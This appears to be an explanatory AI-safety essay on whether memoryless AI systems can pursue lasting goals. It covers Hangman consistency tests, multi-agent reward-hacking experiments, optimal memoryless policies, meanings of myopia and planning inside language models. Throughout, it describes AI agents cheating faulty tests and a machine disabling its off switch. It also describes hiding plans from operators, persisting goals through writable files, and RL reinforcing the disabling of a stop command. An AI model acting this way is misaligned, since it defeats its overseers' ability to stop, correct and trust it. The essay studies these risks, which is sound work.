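| Notes from Mem0, a retrieval memory system | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Mem0 and three similar systems failed at Hangman because they store what has been said in the conversation, which doesn't include the secret word. Results were more mixed in the team's other task, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time with no memory and 50% with Mem0, while Qwen3 32B passed only 18% with the rewritten private notes. A private store makes consistency possible, but the model still has to use it properly.

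In a November 2025 demonstration on Google's Gemini 3, the visible summary of the model's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" as the word for the player to guess. When the player guessed A, the model reasoned from the word "JUNGLE" instead and said that there was no A.

### Consistent answers without a choice

The theorem allows a host without memory to answer consistently. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this with Bulls-and-Cows, in which a player guesses a secret five-digit number and the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. Before each reply, a host with no secret could pick at random any number that fits all its earlier answers, reply as if that were the secret, and then forget it. Its answers would never conflict. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this host, exactly the same as against an honest host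 with a fixed number. Nobody could tell the two hosts apart from the outcomes of the games, but copying the conversation and asking each copy for the number would distinguish them, because only the honest host would always name the same one.

This trick requires a host to check every reply against the whole history, and even occasional lapses can produce contradictions. A simulated host that respected its history on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that ignored its history contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn. Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, which contradicted itself in all of them, first somewhere between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when they guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. Five games from one account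 in one language are a small sample, but they suggest that a product can claim to have a hidden choice when it has none, so an assistant's statements about its own memory are poor evidence about its state.

### A choice fixed by the weights

The proof of the Hangman theorem assumes that the secret could have been either "cat" or "can" with the same weights and transcript. This is true of a choice the model made at random during an earlier call and never wrote down, but not of a choice that follows from the weights.

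A program could always use "planet" as its secret word and work out each reply from that word. It sees only the transcript, all its replies fit one word, and a player who doesn't know the program can't identify the word until enough letters are revealed. This program meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them, so their theorem, as worded, is too broad. The program could also vary its word from game to game by applying a fixed rule to the player's opening message, which stays in the transcript. An appendix to the paper comes close to this point, noting that a model that always picks the likeliest next word would, given a fixed prompt, always choose the same secret.

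Language models can learn to make the same hidden choice in every conversation without any memory between calls. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers trained 20 copies of a small model, each to give hints about one secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints and store it in its weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) checked that such a model had learned the right word by asking for a hint 1,000 times per scenario and having another model rate how clearly each answer pointed to the word.

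Models without such training don't seem to do this reliably. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 17 models by telling them to think of a number and then asking whether it was each of the candidates. If a model had settled on one number, its probabilities of answering "yes" would add up to one across the candidates. Most models strongly favoured "no" whichever number the question named, so the total was below one, and the larger versions of one model family did worse than the smallest. Baldelli and colleagues found that models favour certain secrets, with GPT-OSS 120B naming "planet" most often. A strong preference like this means that the weights partly fix the choice, yet without memory that model passed the Hangman test only 12% of the time.

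The theorem excludes only a fairly narrow case. A system that sees only the public transcript cannot randomly choose a secret plan in one call and keep to it in the next, unless it hides the plan in the wording of its public replies. It can still arrive at the same plan every time if the plan follows from its weights and input. An assessor concerned about lasting aims should worry more about this second possibility, which, like the chess engine's goal, needs no storage between calls.

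### State that passes between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output can become another's input, so the group can have state even if no member does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly such inputs can change behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once for every round it played.

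Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

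The weights were fixed throughout, so the difference came from what the agents saw. The experiments are in effect repeated-request tests with a known store, and Vaid changed one line of the file at a time to find out which information mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why the audit line reduced copying. The cheat also supplies working code for a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

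In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the shared file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents did so without it. An assessor comparing one agent with a team has to give both the same instructions, or a change in wording will look like an effect of the team.

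Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a simple 95% interval for the second difference runs from about −3 to 17 percentage points, so the notes may well have had a moderate effect, though the result is also consistent with no effect.

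Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent by building networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Exposure to cheating can't explain all of this, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On the other problem used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

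The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, and also on the model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so we can't infer from the results how often such a chain starts in ordinary use. We also can't infer that the agents came to share a lasting aim. They passed on a method and perhaps a sense of what was allowed, and that was enough to make a test of a single agent a poor guide to how the team would behave.

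## How a function without memory can pursue a goal on every call

An assessor who finds that a system keeps no state anywhere can't rule out that it pursues a goal, because in many problems the best action depends only on the present situation. This is a theorem for one large class of problems, and its conditions show where memory starts to matter.

### A table from situations to actions

The theorem covers Markov decision processes (MDPs), the kind of decision problem that the power-seeking theorems use, with a discount factor below 1. These problems are fully observed, meaning the system sees which situation it is in. That situation and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. According to the theorem, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so we could write it as a table with one row per situation. A policy that also consults every past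 situation and action can't do better. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs" and proves that a single table is optimal from every starting point.

The proof uses the Bellman equation. Let v(s) be the largest total of discounted reward that any policy can expect from situation s. Then

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × average of v(s′) ],

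where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the average runs over the situations s′ that might come next.

This equation has exactly one solution. We can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the next two differ by at most γd, because the guesses enter only through an average multiplied by γ. Repeating this makes all guesses converge to the same values. The table lists an action that reaches the maximum in each situation, and following the table earns exactly v(s).

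A policy with a perfect memory can't get a total above v(s) either. Suppose it acts for one step, then stops and receives a final reward equal to v for the situation it has reached. It had the same actions to choose from as the table, so its total is at most v(s), whatever its memory contains. The same argument works for any number of steps. After n steps the final reward has a weight of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total the policy would get if it never stopped is also at most v(s).

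The off-switch machine disables a live switch and otherwise works. This rule is a table of this kind with two rows, since the machine has no choices left once it is off. At γ = 0.9, the row for a live switch has a value of 9 and the row for a disabled switch has a value of 10. Working once with a live switch and then following the table has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 9 = 5.05, which is less than 9, so the table satisfies the Bellman equation.

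Real systems are rarely optimal, but a related result applies to suboptimal policies too. RL Theory's online lecture *The Fundamental Theorem* proves that for any policy and any starting point, some memoryless policy takes each action in each situation as often as the original does, when later occasions are given less weight. The two policies therefore get the same expected total reward, with later rewards discounted in the same way. The memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random, and a different starting point may require a different memoryless policy.

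Most interesting problems have too many situations for a written table. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a program that used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position and chose the move with the best estimate. After 1.5 million games against itself, the last version listed lost to top professionals by a single point over 40 games. The network's weights replaced the table. The program needed no memory of earlier moves to play towards a win many moves away, because a backgammon board shows everything that matters about the game so far.

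With a fixed deadline, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the table needs a row for each combination of situation and time left. A system without memory can follow such a table only if its input includes a clock.

### Where memory matters

A corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right. A robot starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It picks up a key when it enters cell 1, and it opens a door when it enters cell 5 with the key.

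A fixed rule whose only input is the robot's cell never succeeds, because it must always output the same move in cell 3. If that move is "right", the robot never gets to the key. If it is "left", the robot may fetch the key but turns back every time it returns to cell 3. A rule that also takes as input whether the robot holds the key can send it left from cell 3 until it has the key, and right after that. The robot then passes through cells 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and opens the door after six moves. Like the off-switch machine, this rule needs no memory, because holding the key shows that the robot has been to cell 1.

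Choosing at random helps a robot that cannot see the key. If it tosses a fair coin in the three middle cells, it opens the door after 28 moves on average. The best possible odds reduce this only to about 27.7. The robot doesn't need a coin in the end cells because each allows only one situation. In cell 1 it always has the key, and in cell 5 it never does unless it has already finished. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves more generally that, with discounted rewards, some best memoryless policy makes a fixed choice wherever the observation identifies the true situation.

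The cost of missing information has no upper limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two situations that look identical and two actions, A and B. In each situation one of the actions earns R and moves the system to the other situation, where the other action is the right one. A wrong action costs R and leaves the system where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

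| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the true situation | 10 |
| Remembers its last action and alternates | 8 at worst |
| Picks A or B at random, without memory | 0 on average |
| Always picks the same action | −8 at best |

Making R larger increases every gap in proportion. Here one remembered fact, the last action, recovers nearly all of the loss.

Finding a good memoryless rule can also be hard. Kaelbling and colleagues report that Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best fixed rule from observations to actions is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In their example, an agent leaves an office for a printer and may find itself in either of two stretches of hall that look the same but require opposite directions. Any fixed rule takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. The best random rule goes east with probability 2 −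 √2, or about 0.59, which is a complicated answer for such a small problem. These are worst cases, though, and memoryless rules often do fairly well in practice.

A system without memory can also store information in its surroundings. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compare this to tying a string around a finger or leaving a book by the door to remember it. They add a few bits to the environment that the agent can set, clear and see. With enough bits, the best memoryless rule performs optimally. In one of their test problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is loaded, and one bit is enough to solve the problem.

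A robot that cannot see the key could also solve the corridor with one bit, by switching on a lamp in cell 1 and going right whenever the lamp is on. This takes seven moves if flipping the switch uses a step, and six if the robot can flip it while moving. A single flag that a system can both write and read may therefore undo the protection that statelessness seemed to give.

Learning to use such a flag can also be difficult. In *The act of remembering* (2020), two standard learning algorithms could not consistently solve a small task in which gravity was sometimes on and sometimes off, even though one bit was enough to record whether it was on. The agent could set the bit regardless of what had happened, leaving itself a false record of its situation.

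Language models have had similar trouble even with full information. van Duijn and colleagues describe models that made pieces appear and vanish between moves when asked to play a board game against themselves. The full list of moves determines the position, but the models did not work it out reliably. The studies they cite for this kind of failure date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better. The theorem guarantees that a good table exists when the input contains everything relevant, but a trained model may not have learned it.

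### Working out the plan again on each call

A system can also work without a learned table by making a plan from its current input on each call, taking the first step, and discarding the rest. In fully observed problems with a constant discount factor, its actions still follow a single course, even though it keeps no plan from one call to the next.

The robot in cell 3 works out the six-move plan, goes left, and forgets everything. In cell 2, without the key, it plans again and finds the last five moves of the plan it forgot. This happens because the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point reached, which Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves a form of this principle for these problems, showing that a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an action that is best given the optimal values of the situations that may follow.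 Those values are the same on every call, so the plans made on different calls agree.

The system doesn't need to store the values either. *Memoryless Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (Bertram and Wei, 2018) gives an algorithm for problems with no randomness and few sources of reward. The algorithm follows the optimal policy by calculating the value of each situation only when that value is needed.

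Replanning can be more robust than following a stored plan. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a navigation method that resembles steering through a harbour from one landmark to the next. It recalculates the best point to aim for at every step, so if the vehicle drifts off course, the next calculation starts from its new position. A robot that carried out six stored moves without checking its position would fail if someone pushed it back a cell.

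When future rewards are discounted, ties between the best actions do no harm, because a policy that switches freely among them is still optimal. Without discounting, opening the door next year is as good as opening it now, so a planner that starts afresh on each call could put it off forever.

The robot keeps to the same course only if the goal and the information are consistent from one call to the next. If one call's input wrongly shows the key still in cell 1, that call will send the robot back for a key it already holds.

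The goal can change between calls even though the weights do not. Suppose a machine values today's reward in full and reward on any later day at half. Servicing its motor gives a reward of −3 that day and 5 the next. Servicing today is worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, while servicing tomorrow is worth −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the machine plans to do it tomorrow. The next day it repeats the calculation and postpones the service again. A constant daily discount factor prevents this, because delaying a whole plan by a day then multiplies all its discounted rewards by the same factor.

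Hidden information also causes disagreement. Singh and colleagues show that in partly observed problems there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. If the robot in the corridor cannot see the key, tending to go left in cell 3 helps it before it has reached cell 1 but hurts it afterwards. Each call receives only "cell 3" in both cases, so the policy has to compromise between them.

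### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

Calls can share a goal only if each one gets it from somewhere, such as the prompt, which is the text that a user or program supplies. If a user writes "find me the cheapest flight to Oslo", that goal lasts for a single call. If an agent product resends the instruction each time it goes through its loop, the goal lasts until the loop ends or the operator stops sending the instruction.

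The other source of a goal is the weights. Training may leave a model with a disposition that affects its choices even when nobody has asked for it, such as a tendency to favour outcomes in which it keeps running. Every call that uses those weights shares the disposition, whoever makes the call. Starting a new conversation or erasing the product's memory does not remove it. The developers would have to change or replace the weights, or keep the disposition from affecting the output.

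Prompted goals depend on the weights too. In "feudal" learning, an early design for learning agents that Kaelbling and colleagues also describe, a high-level module issues commands and rewards a low-level module for carrying them out, even if this brings no reward from outside. The low-level module learns which action suits each combination of command and situation. When a new command comes, it immediately stops acting on the old one but keeps its learned tendency to carry out commands. Similarly, the flight to Oslo is an instruction-following language model's goal in only one call, but the model's learned tendency to help with whatever the prompt requests is present in every call.

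An assessor can test whether a goal comes from the prompt or the weights by varying the prompt. If a system protects its off switch only when told to keep a service running at all costs, the goal came from the prompt. If it does so while translating letters, booking flights and correcting spelling, the goal more likely comes from the weights. This test could miss a disposition that appears only in rare contexts, so finding nothing mainly shows that the tendency is not widespread.

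### Goals about the world and goals about one answer

Whether calls that share a disposition work towards the same end depends on what the goal is about. "The door is open" is a goal about the world, so any copy of the system can advance it, and one copy can continue from where another stopped. "This answer gets a high score" is a goal about one call's own output. If a thousand calls each have such a goal, they have a thousand different goals, and improving the next call's score does nothing to advance the current call's goal.

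To see the effect on a drive, suppose each step of the off-switch machine is a separate call. If each call maximizes only the reward for its own step, it works, because working earns 1 and disabling the switch earns 0. If each call maximizes the machine's total discounted work, with γ = 0.9, the first call disables the switch so that later calls can do more work. The two machines have the same input, the same actions and no memory, and differ only in the scope of the goal.

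| | Goal about the world | Goal about this call's output |
|---|---|---|
| **From the prompt** | "Keep this website online." The goal ends with the call, but the call has reason to arrange for later calls to pursue it. | "Translate this letter well." Nothing is left to pursue after the output. |
| **From the weights** | Every call favours, say, the model's continued operation, and all calls can contribute to it. | Every call wants its own answer to score well, with no stake in other answers. |

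In the website example, a call whose goal is to keep the site online is more likely to succeed if the next call has the same goal. If it can write to a file that later calls read, it has a reason to copy its instruction there. A goal that would otherwise end with the call can persist this way if the goal is about the world and the call has somewhere to write.

A less obvious weakness of goals about a single output is that they can depend on events after the call ends. For example, if the goal is to get a good mark for an answer that a person will mark next week, anything that affects the marking in the meantime is relevant, including who does it and whether they see the evidence. Such a goal is safest when the score is settled immediately by something the output cannot influence.

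A system with goals about the world is also limited when no information passes between calls. Two copies running at the same time may both set out to fetch the same key. They can coordinate only on what follows from their weights and inputs, just as a model without notes cannot stick to a secret word it chose at random. This somewhat supports Drexler's view that memory-free copies would find it harder to collude. However, they can still all work toward the same outcome when the input makes it obvious what to do. Experiments are needed to determine the scope of the goals that training tends to produce.

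### Whether a recomputed goal is a lasting objective

People who consider stateless systems safe can object that none of this amounts to a lasting objective, because a system would have to carry such an objective from one moment to the next, and a stateless system carries nothing. They would say that the system solves one problem per call and then stops, and that an observer who sees one purpose behind a thousand calls is reading it into a series of separate events.

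This distinction makes little difference for predicting behaviour. A robot that stores its plan and a robot that works it out again at every step make the same six moves through the corridor. If someone blocks the way to the door, both will respond in the same way, provided both take account of the obstacle. If the system has a reason and the means to disable an off switch on each call, the switch is at risk whether or not we say that the calls share an objective. The objection is right that nothing lasts in the working memory, but a drive doesn't require that. The weights and the part of the world that the goal is about do last from one call to the next.

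Training a language model to predict the next word does not rule out its having a goal within one call. A variant of the objection holds that it does, because all the model does is predict the next word. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system computes. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to keep a vow of celibacy. Likewise, prediction shaped the model's weights without settling which calculations they perform. This argument is not evidence that any particular model has goals, still less goals that concern the world beyond the current answer.

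The objection is stronger when applied to control. A stateless system has to recover its goal and its progress from the input on every call, so whoever controls the input has considerable influence over what it does. Operators can withhold a fact that a plan depends on, or describe the situation differently in different calls. They can also run the same call many times and compare the results, which is difficult with a system that remembers earlier runs.

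Occasional lapses also matter more for some plans than for others. If the corridor robot stands still on one call in ten, it needs about 6.7 calls on average instead of six, because the next call carries on from the same cell. A plan that depends on secrecy is more fragile. If it needs 100 calls, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting the plan to the operators, the plan stays secret only about 37% of the time. But the calls may not be independent, because they share the same weights. If one call would never report the plan, the others may never report it either.

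## Establishing which kind of short-sightedness a system has

A developer who calls a system myopic may mean that it doesn't think about the future, that it doesn't value the future, or that it ignores the effects of its own output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay on large language models (LLMs), separates these meanings because each rules out different behaviour.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

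Suppose a program forecasts each morning whether customers will rush to withdraw their savings from a bank by evening. It reasons about the future, because it simulates how rumours might spread during the day. If it values only the accuracy of today's forecast, it is myopic in its values. If it also ignores that customers read its forecasts, it is consequence-blind.

The program becomes dangerous if it loses only its consequence-blindness and starts to account for the effects of its own forecasts. A forecast of a rush of withdrawals can cause one, so the program might forecast a rush at a healthy bank because issuing the forecast would make it come true. It could do this while still looking only one day ahead, since a rush can happen within a day.

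A system that doesn't think about the future can't work out that disabling its off switch would help it later. But the off-switch machine described earlier could follow a two-row table that training had filled in, without predicting anything. Short-sighted thinking therefore rules out only the drives that a system would have to work out for itself, and the essay goes too far in concluding that such a system should not pursue anything for instrumental reasons. Short-sighted thinking also makes a system much less capable, since many tasks require some anticipation.

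A system that places no value on the future beyond its horizon won't have drives whose benefits come after that point, as in the off-switch example, but it could still have drives whose benefits come sooner, such as a drive to tamper with today's score. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen mentions a speculative exception in which a myopic system has an immediate reason to work towards a distant outcome, because it believes that a future AI is running it in a simulation and will reward it for helping AI take power.

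Consequence-blindness rules out every instrumental drive, because such a drive requires choosing actions for their outcomes. It doesn't rule out the behaviour such a drive would produce, which can arise for other reasons. A consequence-blind model that continues a thriller will have the villain seize power if villains in thrillers usually do. The plan serves the villain's goals rather than the model's, but it can still do damage if a product connects the model's text to real tools.

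All three terms can describe either a training objective or a trained system, and the two can differ. Suppose developers reward each answer separately, which makes the objective myopic, but training happens to produce a model that also has the goal of staying in service. On ordinary questions, this model gives the same answers as one whose only goal concerns the current answer, so it earns the same reward and training does not remove the extra goal. A system trained on a long-horizon objective can also develop short-sighted habits if it never explores far enough to find the later rewards, as happened to DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

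### What next-token training rewards

LLMs start with pretraining on existing text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. This objective is short-sighted only in the sense of being consequence-blind. It rewards thinking ahead and gives weight to later tokens, though people often call it myopic because each loss concerns a single token.

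Anticipating later tokens helps a model predict the next one, which often depends on what follows it. A strong chess player chooses each move with later moves in mind, so a model predicting the next move in a game record does better if it considers later moves too. Even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the following word.

The weight on later tokens comes from the architecture. Almost all LLMs are transformers, which compute a list of numbers called a hidden state at each position. The computation at later positions can use earlier hidden states through a mechanism called attention. So if the prediction at position 50 is poor, training adjusts both the computation at that position and the computation at position 10 that fed into it.

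Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set this out mathematically. Training lowers the total loss over all n positions, and the adjustment to the computation at position i depends on

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₂ + … + ℓₙ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss at position i. Only the first term concerns that position's own prediction. Over a sequence of 64 tokens there are 64 such terms and 2,016 that concern a later prediction, although the count doesn't show how large each effect is. The horizon of pretraining therefore reaches the end of the training sequence. It reaches no further, because the hidden states from one sequence play no part in predicting the next.

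A model with limited capacity may therefore give up a little accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a harder one. For example, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't reward it for steering the text. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change the next token or make later tokens easier to predict.

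### Oesterheld's toy model

In a comment on the essay, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld uses a toy model to show how training can give weight to later predictions and still be consequence-blind. The model has to predict z₁ from an input x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. It has three parts:

y = f(x)

z₁ = g₁(y)

z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The first part, f, processes the input for both predictors. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the error on z₂. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not g₁'s prediction.

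Suppose z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ is the next one, and only g₁ is large enough to compute such numbers from scratch. For x = 10 the answers are 55 and 89. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, the last two digits would give g₂ the previous Fibonacci number, and g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training won't produce this behaviour, because it never adjusts g₁ to reduce the error on z₂, and the extra decimals make g₁'s own answer slightly wrong. This makes g₁ myopic in its values but not in its thinking, since training would favour working out z₂ if that helped g₁ predict z₁.

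Training adjusts the shared part, f, to reduce both errors, so a small f may lose some accuracy on z₁ to gain more on z₂. This means f is not myopic in its values. But training gives f no incentive to influence g₁'s prediction to improve accuracy on z₂, because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicts.

For example, suppose z₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z₂ is always 0 after a 0 but a coin toss after a 1. A model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability for z₁ has an average loss of 0.69 on z₁ and, at best, 0.35 on z₂. If it gives 0 a probability of 0.9 instead, its loss on z₁ rises to 1.20, and its best possible loss on z₂ stays at 0.35 because z₁ is still 1 in half of the examples.

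Now suppose the developers let the model generate z₁ itself and reward it for a low loss on the z₂ that follows. It can always generate a 0, which brings the loss on z₂ to zero. Training rewards steering once the model's output affects what comes next and the score depends on the result.

The argument from fixed text is less certain when the training data includes the output of similar models, because the model is then partly predicting itself. The essay leaves open how this affects what the model learns.

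### How much early computation serves later tokens

Wu and colleagues tested how much the weight on later tokens matters in practice. They considered two explanations for why hidden states help with later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

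To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", so that later losses no longer adjusted earlier computation, although later positions could still read the earlier hidden states. They measured pre-caching by the resulting increase in loss, which they called the myopia gap.

They first built a task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is simply xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

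sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A small two-layer model has trouble computing ten sines at once. It does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives, before the sine is useful, and adds them up later. Ordinarily trained models learned to do this even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never used. Their loss, divided by p, was 0.096 at p = 0.01 and 0.0074 at p = 1. The myopic models had losses of 1.10 and 1.26 on the same measure, and a model that always answers zero also has a loss of 1.26.

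The gap was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early LLM, and 124 million parameters. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which suggests that most of this benefit came from breadcrumbs.

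The gap grew with size in the Pythia family of models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started from Pythia models that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from switching training methods. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. All these models are small by current standards, so if the trend has continued, pre-caching matters more today.

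### Planning inside trained models

Researchers also look for plans in a model's hidden states. They can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts something, such as a later word, from those states. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning). The representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word (backward planning).

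*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, which comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, it built the second line differently and ended it with "habit". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating hidden states into plain text and uses it to show that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also prepares "rabbit" in advance.

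Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and changing the internal features for the planned word changed which article it chose. In rhyming couplets, the researchers could push the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original line did, so the study found forward planning but little backward planning.

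Maar and colleagues found both kinds of planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had one billion parameters. They had each model write the second line of a couplet, then deleted the first line and the last word and asked the model to fill in the missing word. The new word rhymed with the deleted line more often than chance. The test also worked for lines written while the researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering their models while the models chose the last word, which may have hidden some of the influence of the earlier words. Both teams found that planning increases with model size.

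Information about a later word can also be present without affecting what the model writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, especially in larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line instead. In ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only how common each token is.

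The preceding text can explain much of what a probe finds. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, divided 2,000 model-written stories into events and used probes to predict the type of each coming event, such as whether a relationship would change. The probes beat base rates for at least four events ahead, but the next event was the only one for which they clearly beat predictors that used only the text so far.

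A model may have a plan even when a probe doesn't detect one. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a probe could identify which route a model could have taken but did not. The probe was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Sion points out that this shows the limits of one probe on one set of tasks, not that the model ignored the other routes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task.

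A model can also solve long problems with very little internal planning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The same was true even of a model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The model could solve the long problem because it wrote down each step and read it back.

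An assessor who finds little planning in a model's hidden states can't conclude that the whole system is short-sighted, because it may plan in the text it generates. Finding a plan also doesn't show that the system values the distant future. For example, a model that prepares a rhyme plans ahead to the end of the next line, but this isn't evidence that it values outcomes after the poem is finished.

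### Reward for whole answers and long tasks

After pretraining, developers usually train LLMs further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, a grader scores it, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the text is not fixed, because each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next. Training now favours tokens for their effect on the rest of the answer, so the objective is no longer consequence-blind.

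Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan than pretraining does, though they haven't tested this. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the "a" it wrote.

As Mallen explains, basic reinforcement learning strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. LLM developers typically give a single reward at the end. Without discounting (γ = 1), every action has the same return, so the final result reinforces the first token as strongly as the last. If an agent makes 40 calls to finish a task and gets one reward at the end, the training horizon covers all 40 calls, even if the model keeps nothing between them.

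A task of 40 calls can be long enough to produce a drive to avoid being stopped. Suppose that on each call there is a 1% chance that an operator stops the agent, which then gets no reward. If the agent just works through its 40 calls, it finishes with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If it first spends an extra call disabling the stop command, it finishes with probability 0.99. Training will reinforce disabling the command if the agent ever tries it and the reward doesn't penalise it.

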